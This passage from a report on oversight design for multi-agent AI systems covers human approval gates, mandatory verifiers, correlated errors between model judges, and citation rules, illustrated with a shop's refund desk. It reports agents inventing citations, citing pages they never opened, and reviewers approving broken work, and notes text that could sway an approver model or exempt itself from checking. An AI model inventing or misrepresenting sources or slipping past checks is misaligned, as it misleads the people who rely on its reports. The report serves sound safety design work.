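Neither arrangement alerts anyone to a dangerous action that the classifier allowed. Randomly checking approved actions can estimate how common such misses are, but it is a poor way to stop them, because a person who checks 5% of approved actions has only a 5% chance of seeing any given miss.

### Which decisions to keep for people

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor results. That advice makes sense if people review one such change more carefully than they review a prompt that follows dozens of others.

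One reason to keep a person as an approver is that some losses are too large to risk. In the example, about one dangerous action in ten still gets through. A company can accept that if each costs $50, but not if one could erase its customer records. Under the cost rule, a larger possible loss also justifies spending more on each review. A second reason is that the classifier's typical mistake is about what the person consented to, and the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. A third is that a person still has to answer for a serious decision.

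A careless human approver adds delay and a false sense of safety. Someone who signs a request without reading it becomes easy to blame but doesn't make the action any safer. Requiring human approval for high-stakes actions is worthwhile only if the company gives approvers enough time and information to judge each request, and the authority to refuse it.

The law sometimes requires human approval, occasionally from two people. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, but not refund desks or coding agents. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not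 apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Much of this rule's benefit depends on the two people checking separately. If each person catches half of the false matches and their judgements are independent, together they catch three-quarters, but if the second person simply trusts the first, they catch only half. A company that adopts the two-person rule for its largest payments should therefore hide the first person's decision from the second.

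### Fewer, larger and better-described decisions

A sandbox is the simplest way to reduce the number of decisions, because actions inside it need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. But a badly configured sandbox removes the prompts without containing the damage. Fewer prompts may still not be enough, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

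People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch 39% of dangerous ones, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that its steps will be safe, so the gate still has to check each action against the plan.

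A good description of a decision states what will change and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests including in the approval prompt whether the action can be undone. Most coding agents instead show a raw command on one line, which is the least informative form. None of these studies measured how many dangerous actions people catch when the description is good, so a company has to measure this by planting errors in its own cases.

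Anthropic's Claude Code team applies similar ideas to code review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) gives the aim as spending as little human review time as possible without more incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo). Automated checks cover every change. A classifier then sets a risk tier, according to a summary in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. Low-risk changes, such as documentation edits, need no human approval if they pass the checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two.

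Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. The team had also improved its automated checks and its ability to undo mistakes, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the tiers. Still, the results show that people can read less per change without the team having to revert a larger share, at least where software is easy to restore.

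Approvers' habits also need monitoring. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having someone else check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate changes. People can also supervise without approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt.

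### The refund desk's approvers

The shop's supervisor handles 72 approvals on an average day and spends two minutes on each. Of these, 47 need review only because the customer's 30-day total is above $200 but no more than $500. The shop gives those 47 to a new approver model, which has no tools and no part in preparing refunds.

For each case, the gate gives the approver model the proposed payment, the order record, the customer's earlier refunds and the shop's policy. It withholds the payments agent's explanation. Unlike auto mode, it also withholds the customer's message, because a customer can't approve her own refund the way a Claude Code user can approve an action, and her message could contain text written to sway the model. Without the message, the approver model can't judge whether her story is plausible, so it must refuse whenever the records alone leave doubt.

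Refunds the model approves join the routine 6 p.m. payments under the supervisor's standing approval. Refusals and cases the model doesn't answer go straight to her. Takeovers, totals above $500 and unusual reasons never go to the model.

If the approver model refuses three of its 47 cases and passes them to the supervisor, she has 28 decisions a day instead of 72. In the same 144 minutes, she can spend about five minutes on each. The shop plants wrong refunds in both queues. The supervisor used to catch half of them, and if the model catches less than half, its cases go back to her.

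The fourth claim from the customer with the $60 lamps now goes to the approver model first. It refuses, and the supervisor's screen shows this:

- Action: pay $60 to the card that bought the fourth lamp.
- Effect: the customer will have received $240 for four lamps in two weeks.
- Can we undo it? No. After payment, the shop can only ask for the money back.
- Reason for review: four claims in two weeks for the same product, each with a different fault.
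- Records: four order files and the customer's four messages.
- Choices: pay, refuse, or wait until the warehouse has inspected the lamps.

She chooses to wait, and the gate holds the $60 until the warehouse reports.

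## Requiring a second check of the work

The supervisor can judge the claim for the fourth lamp only if the amounts and records on her screen are correct, and the verifier's job is to check them. When a company makes verification mandatory, the gate holds finished work until the verifier returns a result. The agent that did the work cannot skip this step, regardless of its confidence in the answer.

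### Four kinds of check

A verifier can check work by running it, redoing it, comparing it with records or reading it. Running it usually gives the strongest evidence. A programmer who knows the right output for a given input can test whether a program produces it, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If the agent that wrote the program also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way.

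To check a calculation, the verifier can redo it from the same inputs without seeing the first answer, and a program can compare the two results. This catches errors in arithmetic and method, but not a wrong input, because both calculations use it. Comparing the inputs with accurate records catches wrong inputs, such as a price of $84 that an agent invented when the order file lists $48. Even if the facts are accurate, they may not justify the conclusion.

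Reading the work is the weakest check, because the result is only the reader's opinion and a fluent mistake can look correct. For some questions, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is kind enough, it is the only check available. This ranking of checks is only a rule of thumb, since a test that covers only trivial cases proves less than a careful comparison with bank records.

A model that reviews work by reading it does better when it can also use stronger checks, such as running code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built the code reviewer for Codex. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole project and could run code.

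### What to decide in advance

The designer has to specify what the verifier checks. "Check this refund" could mean checking only the amount, or also whether the customer is entitled to it. The result should apply to one exact version of the proposal, because otherwise a worker could change the proposal after it passes.

The verifier also needs a standard, such as a written policy or a list of questions with definite answers. A model asked only whether work is "good" may well judge its style.

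A verifier that sees only the worker's summary can find contradictions in it but can't tell whether it is true. The verifier should therefore be able to read the records and run tests. It should not be able to repair the work, because it would then be checking its own repairs.

A rejection needs a consequence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" as one type of failure among agents that work for different people. To prevent it, the system can block rejected work, give the worker one chance to correct it, and send it to a person if the verifier rejects it again. Longer negotiation between the worker and the verifier is risky because agents tend to defer to their colleagues. If the verifier doesn't answer, the work should stay blocked.

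### How often verification fails

The best-known classification of failures in teams of models is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by examining seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. The annotators read records of the runs, named the failures they saw and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

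Problems with verification accounted for 23.5% of the failures. The team stopped too early in 6.2% of all failures, checked the result only partly or not at all in 8.2%, and checked it but reached the wrong conclusion in 9.1%. Poor coordination between agents accounted for 32.3%, and the remaining 44.2% came from system design, a category that includes agents that did not follow their instructions or repeated steps.

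Wrong checks were slightly more common than missing or partial ones. ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, wrote a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess, yet its reviewers approved it. They had checked superficial things, such as whether the code compiled.

Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev so that a run ended only when the team had dealt with its reviewers' concerns. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, it rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. In AG2, another of the systems, adding a verifier made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4. ChatDev's gain of five tasks is small and comes from a small sample, and the review may not explain all of it because the new loop also gave the team more attempts.

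Those results belong to the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the MAST types to newer models that investigated IT faults, and found wrong checks in many runs that succeeded as well as in most that failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives these rates:

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong check | Successful runs with a wrong check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
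| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Some gap between the columns is inevitable, because a run that accepts a wrong answer usually fails. The last column is more worrying for a designer, because it means a good final result doesn't prove that the checking worked. None of these three models is among the strongest of late 2026. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, also found that wrong verification was one of the two main errors in failed runs, along with ignoring what another agent had contributed. That analysis covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often verification goes wrong overall.

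MAST also leaves out many practical failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 63% of the failures collected from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, fell into categories with no counterpart in MAST. A company therefore can't assume that a verifier would address 23.5% of its own failures.

### When two verifiers miss the same errors

If one verifier misses too much, a company can add another, but the benefit again depends on how far their errors overlap. For verifiers with the same miss rate m, the share of errors that both miss is

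m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the addition from shared blind spots. If each verifier misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. With the same miss rate, other correlations give these results:

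| Correlation ρ | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

A company can calculate ρ by giving both verifiers the same set of known errors. If each misses 20 out of 100 errors, including 12 that both miss, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

A low correlation between two verifiers' misses helps only if the second verifier catches a reasonable number of errors. In Anthropic's August test, the correlation between people's misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but people added almost nothing because they caught so few commands.

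Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13%.

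These rates can't be used as ρ in the formula because they measure how often two models' wrong answers match on questions both got wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question. The rates still matter when a verifier redoes a calculation, because if worker and verifier are both wrong but get different answers, comparing the answers reveals a problem. At Helm's average rate, that would happen in 40% of the cases in which both are wrong.

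### Whether a different developer's model helps

Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that running a verifier on a different developer's model, as the refund desk does, helps a little. With other measured features held constant, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic design added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. But accurate models shared more wrong answers even when their developers and designs differed. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

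Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. When the two models have equal error rates, k equals ρ. Goel and colleagues' own measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities each model assigns to its answers.

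A model is a less reliable judge of another model's work when the two make similar mistakes. Earlier research found that model judges favour their own output, a tendency called self-preference. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as judge avoids this bias. They had nine judges mark other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

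All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim, Garg and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The bias can therefore arise even when a judge doesn't recognise a related model. A judge also marks right answers as wrong when it would not have given them itself, so it underrates models more accurate than itself.

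Both studies date from 2025 and mostly concern exam questions that the judges answered from memory. A verifier that opens an order file can read the price there instead of relying on memory, so giving it access to evidence should reduce shared errors more than switching to another developer's model. Using another developer's model is still reasonable if it costs about the same, but the company should measure how often the models make the same errors on its own work.

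### Evidence from code review

The most experience with models checking models comes from code review. According to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents opened more than 17 million pull requests (proposed code changes) in June 2026.

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code for Codex and reviews it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote alone. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the model's own code. However, if the model misses the same problem when writing and reviewing, it makes no comment, so the missed problem can't affect either rate.

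In a second test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using only a small fraction of the computing that it took to write the code. As the researchers reduced the reviewer's computing, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This test has a similar limit to the first, because the known problems were ones that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed. The test therefore left out errors that both generations of reviewer missed, so the true catch rate is probably lower.

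OpenAI deliberately let its reviewer miss more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. It values a possible comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment is 60% likely to be right, takes $5 of someone's time to check, and causes $10 of further trouble if it is wrong. If a correct comment saves $50, the expected value is $30 − $5 − $4 = $21. If it saves only $5, the expected value is −$6 and the reviewer should leave it out. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a similar change from thoroughness to fewer, more useful comments. This suits a tool that advises people, but a company whose verifier controls a large payment may accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

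Two large studies from 2026 cover AI review in public projects, but neither measures how many errors the reviewers caught. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI product had reviewed, or 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review.

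Three of the four products with enough reviews to compare left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own code than on other products' code. Copilot, for example, left 2.35 comments per pull request on its own code and 1.49 on other products' code. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that products review their own code too leniently, because a minority of pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference, and the two groups of pull requests may have differed in size and language. Two products can also run on the same model, so some of the other products' code may have come from the reviewer's own model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better test, in which researchers plant known defects in code and compare reviewers that run on the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one.

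In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that moved from human review to review by language models and then by agents. Reviews started by an agent or involving several agents tended to finish sooner in projects that had adopted AI gradually or agents rapidly, but tended to take longer in projects that had adopted language models rapidly. Adding an AI reviewer therefore doesn't reliably save time, and a fast review may still be wrong.

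### How a failing verifier shows

An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, but it has to be compared with the error rate. If 5% of the work is wrong, a verifier that catches 80% of errors must reject at least 4% of all the work, and one that approves 99.5% is catching at most a tenth of the errors. If only 0.5% of the work is wrong, a perfect verifier would also approve 99.5%. The company needs to audit a random sample of the work to estimate the error rate.

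Another sign is a verifier that comments only on style. The company can count the comments that led to a change in an amount, a fact or a program's behaviour. The verifier's own labels are less reliable. CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, labelled about 30% of its comments on Codex's code "potential issue" and 20% "nitpick", but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb caution that nobody has validated these labels.

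People can pay less attention to reviews even as they keep doing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but they left fewer comments per thousand lines of code. A company that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed this decline.

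Many checks don't take place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for about 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from agents. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that projects decide which reviews to skip by how risky a change seems. Among projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often than bug fixes looks doubtful, because a bad test weakens the check on all later code that relies on it.

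The most direct way to measure a verifier's catch rate is to plant errors in the work it checks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes two ways to make these errors. Testers can alter correct output from a clean run, using MAST's failure types as a guide, or replay failures from earlier runs. They should insert the errors at hand-overs and include some that are well-formed but false, because checks of format and range won't catch them. For example, "$48" would pass both checks even if the customer paid $38.

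A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The tester changes one detail in work that an audit has confirmed as correct.
2. The tester mixes the altered items with unaltered ones in the ordinary queue, so that the verifier can't tell which items are tests.
3. The gate withdraws the altered items before anyone acts on them.
4. The tester records the catch rate for each type of error and the false-block rate for the unaltered items.

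If the verifier catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate for such errors is probably about 67% to 89%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the test is better at identifying bad verifiers than confirming good ones. The company should repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

### When a check is not worth running

Checking takes computing power and time, and people have to deal with the results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. When checks are slow, people may also be more likely to skip them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work. In its customers' periods of highest AI use, the median time in review was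 441.5% longer than in their periods of lowest use, and 31.3% more pull requests went through without any review. Other things may have changed between those periods, and the company has an interest in the subject.

For a first verifier, the earlier cost rule applies: the check is worthwhile if p × L × k exceeds its cost c. A second verifier with the same miss rate saves only

p × L × m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

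Suppose 1% of payments are wrong and each wrong payment costs $500, so the expected loss is $5 per payment. A verifier that misses 20% of errors saves $4 per payment. A second one like it saves another 80 cents if its misses are independent of the first's, but only 40 cents if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If the second check costs 50 cents, it is worth running only when the correlation is below about 0.38. That limit is lower if the second verifier also blocks good payments.

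A second check is usually a waste if the gate has already tested the same condition, or if correcting a mistake later costs less than looking for it now. Having a copy of the worker reread the work with the same inputs and instructions is also a poor use of money, unless tests with planted errors show that the copy catches some of them.

### The refund desk's verifier

The shop records its decisions about the verifier:

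- Work: one version of a proposed refund, including the amount, the card and the reason.
- Standard: the returns policy and the order file.
- Access: unchanged, except that the verifier sees the payments agent's amount only after it has recorded its own.
- Disagreement: the tiers already send cases with a rejected version to the supervisor. If the verifier doesn't answer, the refund stays on hold.

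Suppose the payments agent again proposes $32 for the toaster from the $60 set, although the policy allows only $24. The verifier works out its own amount from the order file and records $24. A program detects the mismatch, and the gate returns the proposal with both amounts.

Over a month, the shop plants 60 errors in the verifier's queue:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 20 of 20 |
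| Another customer's order | 18 of 20 |
| Clearance item returned without a fault, which the policy excludes | 10 of 20 |

The verifier catches 48 of the 60, or 80%. The shop's audit had found that 1% of the refunds it passed were wrong. If the verifier catches real errors at the same rate, about 48 in every 1,000 proposals are wrong, and it rejects 38 of these and passes 10. Its approval rate should then be about 96% or a little lower. If the approval rate rises to 99%, the shop will audit a new sample to find out whether the payments agent has improved or the verifier has got worse.

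The shop also tries a second verifier, from a third developer, on the same 60 errors. It also misses 12, including 9 that the first verifier missed, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.69. Adding it would reduce the misses from 12 to 9. But the order file marks clearance items and the proposal gives the reason for the return, so a rule in the gate can check both. That rule would catch the 10 clearance errors the first verifier missed, leaving 2, so the shop adds it and does without the second verifier.

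## Requiring sources for claims

The refund desk's verifier can check a price quickly because the price is in a known place, the order file. In a larger job, a coordinator may receive forty facts from six agents, and nobody can check them without first finding out where each one came from. Under a citation rule, every factual claim that one agent passes to another must include a pointer to a passage, record or tool result that another party can open.

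A pointer to a source has to be specific enough that the reader can find the fact without searching, such as "order file 7731, payment line" rather than "the customer's records". If the record can change, the pointer also needs a version or the time of reading. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* advises developers to define what a model may cite, set the citation format, and check the citations before a user sees them. A conclusion such as "she is owed $24" needs a list of the facts and policy rules behind it, so that a verifier can check the reasoning separately.

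### Four tests of a citation

A cited source should exist, support the claim, be good enough for the purpose, and be one the agent actually relied on.

Invented sources are the best-known failure. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, recall *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. About half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

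*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were invented. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One invented reference had a real title and the right venue, but every author was wrong, so a program that looked up only the title would have accepted it.

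Rao and colleagues tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the model had invented them. This is a rough estimate, because the archive misses some real pages.

Rao and colleagues then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro use a link checker to find and correct their own broken links. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. However, the paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6% figure. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the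 checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, in some cases for 14 rounds. A gate that runs the check itself and rejects bad links would not depend on how the model responds to the results.

A source can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited answers. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but a judge model rated the page as supporting the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the judge counted uncertain cases as failures and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage.

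More searching made the answers less reliable. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when the model was limited to two tool calls, but only 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked, so a long list of working links is poor evidence of careful research.

Whether a source is good enough depends on the claim. A customer's message is a good source for the nature of her complaint but a poor one for how much she paid. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early agents preferred web pages written to rank highly in search results to more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this, and adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped correct it. A company that works mostly from its own records can go further and list in advance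 which record is authoritative for each kind of fact.

An agent can also reach a conclusion first and look for a source afterwards. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from short extracts in search results. Whether an agent relied on its source matters even when the source supports the claim, because an agent that guessed correctly this time may guess wrongly next time. A tester can check for reliance by altering a record, such as changing the price in an order file from $48 to $38. If the agent still cites the file for $48, it did not rely on the file.

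A program can do part of the work in each test:

| Test | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The pointer opens, and the title, authors and date match | Whether a page that the program cannot open is real |
| It supports the claim | Quoted words and numbers appear in the source | Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning |
| It is good enough | The company accepts this type of record for this type of fact | Whether to trust a source that is not on the list |
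| The agent relied on it | The log shows that the agent opened the source before making the claim | Whether the agent's reading led to the claim |

A program can check more if agents must copy the exact words they rely on. Anthropic's Citations feature links claims to exact passages in the documents a developer supplies. In Anthropic's announcement, a customer, Endex, reports that the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. The testimonial has no published method, so it is weak evidence of what another company could expect.

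### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision measures how many of the citations are good, and citation recall measures how many of the claims have good support:

precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

recall = claims with citations that support them / all claims that need a citation

Suppose the warehouse has now inspected the fourth $60 lamp, the one whose refund the supervisor put on hold. The payments agent proposes a refund of $60 and gives six facts:

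| Claim | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer paid $60 for the lamp | Order file, payment line | Supported |
| The lamp arrived 12 days ago | Order file, delivery line | Supported |
| The customer reports that it flickers | Her message | Supported |
| The warehouse found a loose wire | Warehouse report on the fourth lamp | False: the report gives "no fault found" |
| The policy allows refunds for faulty goods within 30 days | None | Missing |
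| Nobody has refunded this lamp before | Payment log | Supported |

Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Four of the six claims have support, so recall is 4/6, or about 67%. The false citation lowers both figures, while the missing one lowers only recall. If the agent adds the policy's reference, both rise to 5/6, but the proposal is just as wrong because the remaining error is about the fault itself. The averages are useful for comparing systems, but they can't show whether a particular refund is safe to pay.

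Recall also depends on which sentences need a citation. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model decides this. It exempts introductions and summaries of claims that already have citations, and any other factual sentence without a citation scores zero. An agent can improve its score by leaving out facts that are hard to source, so an auditor should also check that the note is complete.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures citation thoroughness, which is stricter than recall. It divides the number of accurate citations in an answer by the number of accurate citations the answer could have included. In the paper's example, four of seven citations are accurate, so precision is 57%. Ten pairings of statement and source would have been accurate, so thoroughness is only 40%. This measure suits a literature review better than a refund desk, where one good record of the price is enough.

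### How citations get lost between agents

A claim can start with a good source and lose it before the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced such losses through three open-source research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). In each system, some agents search the web and write notes, and a coordinator oversees the final report. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

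A judge model compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. It checked for four errors: inventing a claim, using a claim that arrived without a source, dropping all the citations from a sourced claim, and keeping too few of them. On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge's labels matched human labels 76% of the time.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the coordinator. Yet only 31% of the coordinator's sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% for the agents that wrote research notes, so an audit of each agent on its own would have pointed to the note-writers. However, the tracing method is biased towards the coordinator, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made an error, even if an earlier agent also made one.

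Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with error rates from 1% to 15%. AI-Q's summaries of all the results of a search had errors in 62% of sentences. Even verbatim extracts failed in 4% to 6% of cases because they left out context the reader needed. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original document, which is little use to a reader who has only the report.

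Hirsch and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions of AI-Q's coordinator, telling it not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the coordinator extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes had a similar effect on recall and raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the recall gain from either change could be chance. With either change, about 30% of the claims still lacked support. An instruction to cite sources is therefore not enough, and a gate should return any note that lacks a required pointer.

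Anthropic's research system uses a separate agent to add citations. A lead agent plans the work and starts several others, which search in parallel. When the lead agent has enough material, the system passes the findings to a CitationAgent, which reads the documents and the report and decides where each citation belongs. This lets the writer concentrate on the report, and one agent applies the same standard to every citation.

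A citation that another agent adds afterwards can't show what the writer relied on. An agent told to find support may cite a page that only nearly supports the claim, so it needs to be able to return a claim as unsupported. Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for its CitationAgent, but it recommends that agents save their full results in shared storage and send the coordinator a reference, so that less information is lost when results are passed on.

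### A checker with the sources and a critic without them

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that gives different evidence to different reviewers. A Composer drafts a text from supplied documents. A Corroborator compares the draft with those documents and rejects it if any claim lacks support. Accepted drafts go to a Critic, which sees the assignment and the draft but not the documents. The system enforces this restriction by giving the Critic no tool for listing or opening the documents. The Critic scores each draft from 0 to 100, and drafts that score below 85 go back to the Composer.

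The Critic has to judge the draft as an outside reader would, so it works without the sources. A reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The designer withholds the sources because they could bias the Critic's judgement and are not needed to make it, just as a company might hide the first approver's decision from the second.

The system completed 327 of its 474 writing tasks (69%). Another 86 failed, 60 stopped early and one was still running. Each task could produce several documents. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 (52%) as fabricated. Successful tasks took 4.3 rounds on average and cost 29 cents each. In the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

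"Fabricated" here means that the supplied documents didn't support at least one claim, though the claim could still be true. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, partly because the documentation didn't describe features that existed. Better documentation solved the problem without any change to the system. In another task, the Composer had to write a literature review from a partly failed search that had returned only titles, names and short extracts. It first invented themes, then admitted the problem and asked for clarification. The Corroborator classed both responses as fabricated, although the second was honest.

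The Composer later refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response 85. Waites describes the refusal as uninstructed, but the Composer's instructions explicitly forbid fabrication, and instructions shared by all the agents tell them to admit uncertainty. The feedback may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the instructions in this example.

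A checker that tossed a coin would accept about half the documents and reject the rest, so the Corroborator's nearly even split is not the sign of genuine quality control that Waites takes it to be. Measuring its catch rate and false-block rate requires comparing its verdicts with the right answers. Waites did not have experts do this, and no independent check appears to have been published. One is possible because the drafts, verdicts and source documents are public.

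The rise in scores is also weak evidence, because the Critic both gave the feedback and marked the result. The study had no control group, such as a single agent doing the same tasks or a Critic that could see the sources. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, a person supervised the work, and the system itself drafted the paper. Waites acknowledges these limits and presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments. The study shows that a developer can build such a separation with little effort, but it does not show that withholding sources improves the work.

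One passage in the paper's appendix states that the human author vouches for certain technical facts and that the Corroborator need not object to them. That exemption may be harmless here, but a dishonest or confused writer could put the same sentence in any draft, so a checker should take exemptions only from its own settings, never from the text it is checking.

### What accurate citations cannot show

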